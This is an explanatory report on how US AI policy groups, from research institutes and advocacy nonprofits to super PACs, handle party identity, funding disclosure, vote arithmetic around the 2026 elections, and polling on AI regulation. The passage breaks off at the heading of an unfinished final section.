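# How AI Policy Groups Manage Party Politics and Bipartisan Credibility

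## What are AI policy groups, and why does their party identity matter?

AI policy groups are think tanks, advocacy organizations and campaign bodies that try to shape government policy on artificial intelligence. In Washington they brief congressional staff, comment on draft bills, testify at hearings and buy advertisements. In the 2026 election cycle, some also spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates. Some groups want new rules for AI companies and others want fewer, and groups on both sides take money from the companies the rules would apply to.

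Many AI policy groups also say they can work with both Republicans and Democrats, because passing a bill usually takes votes from both parties. A bill needs majorities in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and one party rarely has that many. Control of Congress and the White House also changes often, and an official who thinks a group works for the other party has little reason to read its reports and even less to appear at its events.

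Partisan positioning means the choices that make a group appear close to one party, both or neither, including whom it hires, who pays for it, what words it uses and whom it campaigns for. The group makes these choices itself, but only officials can give it bipartisan credibility, which means that officials in both parties are willing to meet with the group, use its work and be seen doing so.

### Research institutes, advocacy nonprofits and super PACs

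Research institutes produce studies and data for policymakers. Examples are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and RAND, a much older and larger think tank. Such institutes usually are, or belong to, charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may not take part, even indirectly, in a campaign for or against any candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. A charity may hold forums and publish voter guides, but only if these do not favor anyone. Its staff may campaign in their own time, but not in the charity's publications, at its events or with its money.

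*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Chung, 2025), explains that a charity may lobby as long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities. For most charities, no law or regulation puts a number on "substantial", but a charity that wants a numerical limit can opt for one. It may then spend, tax-free, 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. An institute that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, including no more than $62,500 on appeals to the general public. A charity pays a 25% tax on spending above these limits and loses its exemption if it habitually exceeds them by half. According to a 2012 estimate, fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this option.

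Much of an institute's work for Congress may not count as lobbying. Nonpartisan analysis generally does not, nor does testimony that a committee has officially requested. CSET has built its public identity around this kind of work. Its *Funding Policy* calls the center nonpartisan and says that it does not advocate for policies, although its publications may include researchers' assessments of which actions would promote security. Such assessments can be hard to distinguish from recommendations.

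Advocacy nonprofits openly ask for particular laws. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI); Public First Action, which advocates AI safety rules; and Build American AI, which promotes the AI industry's legislative agenda. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a tech entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023. All three groups are 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organizations, which may lobby without limit, even as their only activity. They may also campaign for candidates, as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. The threshold for "primary" is unsettled because the IRS weighs the facts of each case, and Congress has barred it from spending money on a clearer rule. Donors generally get no tax deduction.

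The tax code also somewhat limits how close a 501(c)(4) can be to a party. Chung notes that a group that mainly benefits partisan interests could put its status at risk. The IRS once revoked the status of the Democratic Leadership Council, a centrist Democratic group, on the ground that it served Democratic elected officials. In 2008 a federal court ruled that the agency could not apply the revocation retroactively.

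Neither kind of nonprofit generally has to disclose its donors to the public. Charities report the names of their large donors to the IRS, which generally keeps them confidential. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give those names even to the IRS. Some groups, such as CSET, publish a list anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names several funders and states that the group takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States.

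Super PACs exist to influence elections. They date from two court decisions in 2010. *Citizens United* freed corporations and unions to spend on elections, and *SpeechNow* removed the limits on contributions to committees that spend independently of candidates. *Registering as a Super PAC*, from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the rules, says these committees may accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions but may not give money to candidates or coordinate communications with them. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a report sharply critical of the FEC's recent decisions, describes gaps in these restrictions, including one that lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing.

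The best-known AI super PAC is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 and favors lighter regulation. It works through two affiliates: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By mid-2026 it had transferred $10 million to each, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its opponents in the Public First network copied this design. Carson leads their Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

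A super PAC must report its donors, and the FEC publishes them. But if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the public record may not show who funded that donor. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), an entry in the news outlet's tracker of AI campaign money, shows that the PAC had raised $8.41 million by the end of September. About $7.9 million of it came from Public First Action, which need not name its own donors. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is known to have given Public First Action $20 million only because it disclosed the gift, according to *Public First*, an entry in Citation Needed's database of political spending by tech companies. Leading the Future's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, can also keep its donors private, according to the database's entry on that network.

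Groups that hide their funding risk being accused of astroturfing, which means running a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement while undisclosed interests organize or pay for it. The campaign must pass itself off as something ordinary citizens started, so secret funding alone does not prove the charge.

The legal forms are separate, but the same people often work across them. Carson is president of ARI, which calls itself bipartisan, and also leads a super PAC that works only for Democrats. This is lawful, but a Republican staffer may not distinguish between the two groups.

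### Partisan, nonpartisan, bipartisan and cross-partisan

A partisan group sides with one party. A nonpartisan group sides with neither and stays out of contests between them. A bipartisan group deliberately involves both parties, usually in visible balance. A cross-partisan group brings together people who disagree about most things but support the same measure for different reasons, without asking them to compromise. In tax law, "nonpartisan" has the narrower meaning of showing no bias for or against candidates, so a charity can satisfy the IRS and still seem to half of Congress to be on the other side.

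Suppose a fictional nonprofit, the Potomac AI Project, has the only goal of requiring companies to test, before release, whether their most powerful models could help with biological weapons. It starts out as a nonpartisan group that employs four scientists, lives on a university grant, and discusses the issue in terms of laboratory risk. It becomes bipartisan when it hires a former aide to a Republican senator and another to a Democratic senator, finds a donor from each party, and starts to speak of a shared duty to national security.

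A year later the Project forms a cross-partisan coalition with a nurses' union and an association of evangelical churches, and the three share staff and costs. The union's leaflets are about corporate power and the churches' are about the sanctity of life, but both groups call for the same tests. When the money runs out, the Project accepts most of its budget from one party's big donors, fills its vacancies with staff from that party's last presidential campaign, and starts to present the tests as a way to stop the other party's billionaire friends. It has endorsed no candidate, may well still be a lawful charity, and has not changed a word of its proposal. Officials in the other party will still treat it as partisan, with good reason.

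### The vocabulary of the debate

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes it as both a research field and a practical movement. Its early causes included global poverty. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that by 2019 its leading thinkers regarded rogue AI as the most pressing threat to humanity's survival in the coming century. The movement's richest institution is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is the only donor in the top bracket of CSET's donor list, at $10 million or more, and it also supports ARI. Groups that receive its grants are not necessarily effective altruists, but the association with EA became a liability in Washington.

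"Doomer" is a usually hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction or another catastrophe, though they disagree about how likely that is. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who find extinction plausible enough to justify precautions, including heads of AI companies, from those who think it highly probable, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A post on an effective altruism forum, *some reasons to not say doomer*, argues that the word makes the debate tribal by turning a belief, which evidence can change, into an identity.

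Frontier AI safety policy means rules for the most capable AI models, aimed at severe harms such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. It would include a requirement to test a model before release, but not rules on biased hiring software or deepfakes. The federal government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

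Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters because states have passed AI laws while Congress has mostly debated them. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported the idea. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties. Supporters of preemption say fifty sets of rules would burden companies. The effect of preemption depends largely on whether the federal law sets strong rules of its own or overrides state rules without replacing them.

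### The main camps

Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an early attempt to map the debate, found three groups. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts six. Five are enough to follow the party politics, because Gage's sixth group, the "pragmatists", work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

**Industry-backed opponents of regulation** argue that AI will bring abundance and that heavy rules would protect incumbents and help China. Their main vehicle is Leading the Future, funded by the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gage calls this camp the "Tech Right", a label that fits its economics better than its election strategy, since Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats in May 2026. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told Axios that its candidates would pass a "strong and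 smart national regulatory framework" (*Scoop*, 2026). The camp wants one light federal law instead of many state laws, and Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for that aim in late 2025, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

**AI safety groups**, such as ARI and the Public First network, want binding rules for frontier AI companies and believe both parties have to treat the issue as their own. Public First's chief funder, Anthropic, is also a frontier company, and critics suspect it of seeking rules that suit its business. Donors on the other side, OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz, face the same suspicion. These donors' interests don't settle whether the policies on either side are good.

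**Rights and harms groups** focus on harm that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Their disagreement with the safety camp became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety organization, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training frontier systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in a paper on the two communities that critics said the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected present ones. Rights and harms groups have influence among policymakers but, by Gage's account, spent nothing on the 2026 elections.

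**Left populists** ask who controls AI. They want to make it politically damaging for politicians to take AI industry money, and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. One group, Guardrails Alliance, gets money from tech workers and unions of teachers and professors. Another, Tomorrow Together, is co-led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Of the five camps, this one has the least need for bipartisan credibility.

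**Conservative populists** fear for jobs, families and local communities, and distrust the power of a small technology elite. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as a leading voice and says the camp's proposals are sometimes vague, particularly on labor. The clearer ones include limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data center construction. The camp had no super PAC of its own in 2026, and both industry and safety groups courted its candidates.

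On some questions, some camps agree across party lines. Left and conservative populists both oppose new data centers, for instance, while the industry camp wants them built.

### The political calendar, 2023 to 2026

Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president until January 20, 2025. In his last two years, Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate. In November 2024, Donald Trump won all seven swing states, and Republicans took the Senate and kept the House (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). From January 2025, a group that wanted anything from the federal government had to get it from Republicans.

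Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They take over in January 2027, and Trump stays in office until January 2029. He promised on election night to veto Democratic legislation, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Later counts showed that Democrats will have at least 260 of the 435 House members and, with their independent allies, 56 senators. They will need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans to override a veto.

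## Does support from both parties help a group change policy?

Support from both parties usually helps a bill become law, but it is harder to show that it helps a policy group. Political scientists have measured how legislators fare when they win cosponsors from the other party and how bills fare when varied coalitions lobby for them. The main studies do not measure a group's own standing with the two parties.

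### How many votes a bill needs from the other party

Republicans went into the 2026 elections with 53 senators to the Democrats' 47 (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*), so even a bill that every Republican supports needs seven Democrats to get past a filibuster. That number may briefly rise to eight in mid-December, when Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's special election, could take over a Republican's seat if the Senate is still in session (Brown, 2026, *Answering your questions*).

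The House needs only a simple majority to pass a bill. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown*, whose latest entry is a resignation in April 2026, lists 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies. With those numbers, Republicans can pass a bill alone if no more than one of them defects.

The last column of the table below uses the Democrats' 56 senators and 260 to 262 House members, because two House races were still uncalled on December 4. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

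| Step | Votes needed | Democrats needed for a Republican bill now | Republicans needed for a Democratic bill from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | Simple majority | 0 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 7 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 14 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 (289 with two vacancies) | 71 | 28 to 30 |

These are minimums, which apply only if everyone votes and the majority party votes together. Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that the political scientist Gregory Wawro doubts Democrats will vote "in lockstep". If three Democratic senators oppose a bill, it needs seven Republicans instead of four.

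House Democrats will be able to lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill. Narrow majorities let small subsets of a party "wield a lot of influence", the political scientist Michele Swers says in Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026), but a majority this large takes most of that influence away. An AI policy group will therefore have less need for House Republican votes to pass a bill, and will need them mainly to override a presidential veto.

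A simple majority of senators can approve nominees, pass budget measures and change the Senate's rules. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote threshold without any Republican votes, though Greene describes them as divided on this. Jonathan Bernstein, a political scientist quoted in Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026), expects Lisa Murkowski of Alaska to be nearly the only Republican who joins Democrats on most bills, which would leave them three votes short. Abolishing the threshold might not help them soon, because President Trump could veto what they passed. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) concludes that even sweeping changes could be ineffective until 2029.

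Until then, a federal AI law that Democrats write will need either Trump's signature or the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans. Bernstein was describing most bills, and AI could be an exception, because senators of both parties opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, although removing a provision from a bill is easier than passing a law.

### Do bipartisan bills get further?

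*The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022), the largest relevant study, covers every public bill introduced in Congress from 1973 to 2016. It scores each member on how far their bills advanced, from introduction to becoming law, with an average score of 1.0. It also measures the share of cosponsors who came from the other party, averaged across each member's bills. In 2013–14, for example, Representative Robert Aderholt, a Republican, had two bills with cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one and two of the three on the other, so his figure is the average of 40% and 67%, or about 53%.

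Members with a larger share of cosponsors from the other party did better. An increase of about 19 percentage points in that share was associated with a score 0.08 points higher in the House and 0.06 points higher in the Senate. For an average member, that is a gain of 6 to 8%, roughly what two or three more terms of seniority would bring. The comparison is mainly between the same legislator's record in different Congresses, so the result does not simply reflect some people being better at the job. The benefit did not shrink significantly as the parties polarized or when the majority was larger. It was greatest when about half of a member's cosponsors came from each party, and declined beyond that.

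Bipartisan cosponsors help, but much less than formal power does. In the same House model, chairing a committee adds 2.77 points, about 33 times the effect of the increase in bipartisan cosponsors, and belonging to the majority party adds 0.79. A group that must choose between a committee chair and a balanced list of junior cosponsors should usually choose the chair.

The study compares each legislator with himself or herself, which controls for differences between legislators but not between bills. Uncontroversial bills attract cosponsors from both parties and pass more easily, so some of the apparent benefit of bipartisanship may come from choosing easy subjects. *Can we make legislators more effective?* (Grossmann 2026) discusses Mackenzie Dobson's research on state legislators, which found that training programs did not make legislators more effective, that party competition and the positions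 they held mattered more, and that the usual advice to find bipartisan partners may not work everywhere.

The score also gives no credit for stopping a bill. Harbridge-Yong pointed out in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) that inaction can benefit some legislators, particularly conservatives who want a smaller government. It can also benefit lobbyists. A company that wants no federal AI rules gets its way if Congress does nothing, and it can succeed with one party's help. If it also wants preemption, it needs a law, so it faces the same problem as the safety groups.

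### Diverse coalitions and bipartisan ones

The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz collected organizations' positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and looked at which bills congressional committees took up. Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions of similar groups had no such advantage, and neither did coalitions that gave a lot of money to campaigns.

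Lorenz attributes the association to committee chairs having little time and wanting to know which bills can survive. It was stronger under divided government, when a bill's chances are harder to judge. Lorenz argues in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that divided government in a polarized era fundamentally changes the kind of support a bill needs. Divided government returns in January 2027.

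However, a coalition can be diverse without being bipartisan. Hospitals, unions and universities have different interests, but a Republican may see them all as allies of the Democrats. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) separated the two qualities by examining comments that organizations had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions that included different kinds of organizations, but did not favor those of bipartisan coalitions.

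This is the clearest evidence that bipartisanship is not useful everywhere. The finding makes sense because an agency can issue a rule without 60 Senate votes. A group trying mainly to influence technical standards at the Commerce Department may gain more by adding an insurer and a hospital association to its letter than by adding a conservative think tank and a liberal one.

### Do both parties use the same research?

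*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) gives research institutes reason to doubt that good evidence will win over both parties, as they often hope it will. The researchers traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

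The two sides also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in both parties' documents, less than half the share expected by chance. The gap remained when the researchers compared documents on the same subject. In two reports on the minimum wage, for example, a left-of-center institute cited work on how the gains and losses are distributed, while a right-of-center one cited work on lost jobs. The reports cited 62 papers between them, and only one appeared in both.

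This does not show that Republicans ignore evidence, since the two sides may be asking different questions, as they were about the minimum wage. The study also left out centrist and nonideological think tanks, so it cannot show whether an institute such as CSET avoids this pattern by staying neutral.

Papers that both parties cite seem to have more influence. Furnas and Wang (2026) extended the work in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, and Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science* reports that both parties cited 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers. Their influence may come first, since either party is more likely to cite a famous paper. Economics is also cited across party lines more than work on race or gender, and Furnas told Northwestern University, in *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used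 by policymakers*, that "the more political a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be."

### Why a signal has to be costly to fake

Congressional staff cannot check every claim that reaches them. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that they save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of its arguments. Groups then have to find ways to look credible while their rivals try to do the same.

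Suppose ten groups ask a Republican staffer for a meeting. Five would work with either party, and five are quietly working for the Democrats. All ten describe themselves as nonpartisan, which is easy to do whether or not it is true. The staffer can't use the description to tell them apart, so the chance that any one of them is independent is still 50%.

Suppose that four of the five independent groups once publicly backed a Republican bill that Democratic leaders opposed, while only one of the five Democratic fronts did. Four of the five groups with that record are independent, so the staffer can now be 80% confident that any one of them is independent. The record is informative because the fronts had more to lose: they depend on Democratic donors and risk losing them by helping Republicans. In general, a signal separates honest groups from dishonest ones when the benefit of being believed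 is greater than what an honest group loses by sending the signal, but less than what a dishonest group loses.

Spending a lot of money is therefore not enough to show that a group is independent. A rich front can pay for a glossy report or a large reception as easily as a rich independent group can, and the same may be true of hiring from both parties. A group sends a more convincing signal when it does something that would hurt a front in particular, such as publishing a finding that embarrasses a major donor or defending an official whom the group's usual allies dislike. Few groups do this often because it hurts honest groups too.

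Cosponsorship partly fits this theory. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues note that members who compromise risk a primary challenge, and that cosponsors rarely vote against a bill they have signed. A committee chair can therefore take a signature from the other party as evidence that a bill has real support. But the researchers also found that members who sign more of the other party's bills get more signatures from that party in return, so some signatures may be repaid favors.

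### The case for joining one party

A cause that both parties find acceptable may not be a priority for either. Leaders decide what reaches the floor, and they have electoral reasons to prefer issues that distinguish their party from the other one. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues considered this rival to their own theory, in which strong support from the majority party alone may show its leaders that a bill belongs on the party's agenda. Dennis Hastert, a Republican speaker of the House, would advance only bills that most Republicans supported. The study's results went against the rival theory for the average legislator, but an average over thousands of bills is weak evidence about the few that a party cares about most.

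Much major policy has passed with only one party's votes. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a Republican vote, and Republicans passed their 2017 tax cuts without a Democratic one. Such laws can also last, as the Affordable Care Act did through years of Republican attempts to repeal it.

Lobbyists, too, spend much of their effort on people who already agree with them. Hojnacki and Kimball (1998), in *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress*, argue that groups give priority to their allies on a committee, who may then lobby their colleagues. Allies often lack time and expertise, and a group can supply both by drafting amendments or preparing questions for a hearing. Furnas and colleagues describe ideological think tanks as providing such "legislative subsidies" and employing staff who move between government, party and campaign jobs. A party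 is likely to be more willing to share its plans with these staff than with a neutral institute.

The drawback is that the group's influence then rises and falls with the party's. Passing a law with only one party's support also takes unusual conditions. Democrats had 60 votes when the Senate first passed the health law, and the tax cuts passed as a budget measure, which needs only a simple majority. Senate rules largely confine budget measures to taxes and spending, so it would be hard to include a requirement to test AI models before release.

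Bernstein expects the filibuster to end if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. An AI law that a group had spent the previous years helping Democrats draft might then pass with 51 votes. But if Republicans won with no filibuster in place, they could pass a preemption law that the group could not soften.

### What has been tested on AI

The vote arithmetic is the same for AI bills as for any others. It is less certain that the studies' findings apply, because their data end between 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a major political issue in Washington. The cosponsorship study covered bills on every subject, so it is reasonable to expect a similar effect for AI, though perhaps a smaller one if party leaders come to treat AI as a defining issue. Lorenz's result also seems likely to hold, since committee chairs are just as short of time when the subject is AI.

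How much the two parties use the same AI research is an open question. Both may use studies of AI and jobs, as they do other economic research, but studies of biased algorithms may divide them, as other work on race does. No one has shown that officials treat an AI group differently when it makes a sacrifice to show that it is credible.

The change of majority in January 2027 will be a chance to test whether support from both parties helps. Every committee chair in Congress will pass from a Republican to a Democrat, and the witness lists are public. If bipartisan credibility is worth what groups give up for it, groups that have it should continue to be invited to testify, while more partisan groups gain or lose invitations.

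## Is AI regulation a partisan issue among voters and officials?

Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, though the majority is larger among Democrats. The parties' voters disagree more about military uses of AI and cooperation with other countries than about safety checks. Surveys of officials, which are older and smaller, suggest that officials also agree AI needs rules but are more sharply divided over how binding the rules should be.

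### How far apart are the parties' voters?

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults in March. It found that 88% of Democrats, 80% of independents and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI.

Few voters in either party want less AI regulation than they have now. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July survey of 1,320 adults, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most of the remaining Republicans thought it had done about the right amount. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought it had done too much.

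In a survey from February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more AI regulation, according to Annenberg's figures. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* overstated the agreement when it reported that the parties wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure". However, the 24-point gap is about a third the size of the partisan gaps of 65 to 76 points that the same article gives for most other issues.

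People's answers about whether the government is doing enough also depend on what they think of the government, and Republicans held the White House and Congress during all these polls. Pew Research Center (2025) found the two parties equally concerned about AI, but Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate it effectively (54% did). Some Republicans who say the government is doing enough may say so because they trust Trump to handle AI. If so, the gap between the parties on this question is larger than their disagreement about the rules themselves.

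### Which rules divide them?

The partisan gap shrinks when pollsters describe a particular safeguard. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found the parties five points apart on a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a May 2026 poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, that found them six points apart on putting the public interest first.

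| Position | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee an off switch for the most powerful AI | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Put protecting the public interest first | Fox News, May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News, May | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
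| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University, March | 72% | 27% | 45 |

The widest gaps are on questions where the parties already had positions before AI. For example, Republicans prefer acting independently to coordinating with other countries. But after the University of Maryland gave its respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported it.

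People who agree that AI needs rules may still disagree about who should write them. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead, while 15% of each party preferred the states. A third of all respondents were unsure. These results don't show whether respondents support preemption, because someone can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override state laws.

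### How wording and sponsors affect the results

The size of the majority for regulation depends heavily on the question. In a September 2026 poll of 1,202 adults, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Almost anything can count as a guardrail, so people have little to object to. A slightly smaller majority, 86%, supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which suggests that the prospect of delay deters few people.

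Majorities for AI regulation are smaller when the poll question mentions a benefit of light regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute's survey of competitive House and Senate races, instead offered a choice between "regulatory guardrails" and no regulation at all. In that survey, 81% chose guardrails and no more than 8% chose no regulation, but voters who wanted only a few light rules had to choose guardrails.

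Republicans do not seem to apply their general view of regulation to AI. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters, 62% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much, while 61% worried more about too much regulation of business in general. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of AI, while about three in four wanted it to set rules or principles. Voluntary principles might satisfy some of those voters, but most AI safety groups want much more.

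Public opinion on competition with China is harder to interpret. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but the poll did not make people choose between safety and beating China. Industry groups and safety groups can therefore both cite it.

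Several of these polls come from organizations with a stake in the answer. Demand Progress is a progressive advocacy group, and the AI Policy Institute polls to inform policymakers about the risks of advanced AI. The conservative Institute for Family Studies surveyed voters on preemption for the report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which opens by accusing Republican leaders of trying to "jam" preemption into must-pass bills.

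Their totals are still close to those of pollsters without an obvious stake. The institute found 86% support for an off switch, and Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in what it emphasizes. The AI Policy Institute calls party differences on its main safety questions "negligible", but when it asked about a formal government review before release, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favor, a 12-point gap, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

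### Are the parties moving apart?

Polls show little sign so far that voters are becoming more divided by party over AI regulation. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Between the two surveys, the share answering "too little" on regulation rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to local data centers grew much faster, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

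Party may not be the main influence on people's views of AI regulation. In an April 2025 poll by academics, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans backed strict regulation. But party was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, likewise found that political ideology did not shape support for regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it.

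But opinions of AI itself are changing along party lines. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident, while the national average stayed at 46%. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans saw AI more positively than they had a year earlier, compared with 35% of Democrats.

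One explanation is that people have more confidence in a technology when their own party is in charge of it. Beliefs about how AI will affect workers may also matter. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. People who expected AI to replace workers favored policies that would slow or stop job losses, while people who expected it to help workers favored retraining. These beliefs tended to differ by party, which politicians could use to make AI a partisan fight.

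### Do voters follow their party's leaders?

A party cue is a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. Few voters have time to study a bill, so many take the position of politicians they trust. Trump has resisted slowing AI down because of competition with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). If Republican voters simply followed him, they should have been turning against regulation in 2026, but Annenberg's surveys show no such turn. However, other Republican leaders were sending the opposite cue, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who opposed Trump's effort to preempt state laws.

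Experiments on other policies show that the influence of party cues has limits. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) found that people relied less on cues when given clear information about the policy, but encouraging them to think harder had no measurable effect. *Real News, Weak Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party positions reported in real news coverage, which usually includes details of the policy, barely changed most people's views. Earlier experiments with artificial material had commonly found strong effects.

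By this logic, voters should be harder to sway on an off switch, which is easy to understand, than on preemption, which takes some explaining. They may also be easier to sway on AI than on familiar issues. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI.

Fewer experiments have studied AI itself. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. That would give politicians a reason to avoid the issue. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates. This tests whether people excuse their own side, not whether they copy its position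 on regulation. Still, 41% of the 1,477 Republican supporters in one part of the study wanted the development of powerful AI stopped immediately, so many Republicans had concerns that a leader could encourage or calm.

### Does the issue affect votes?

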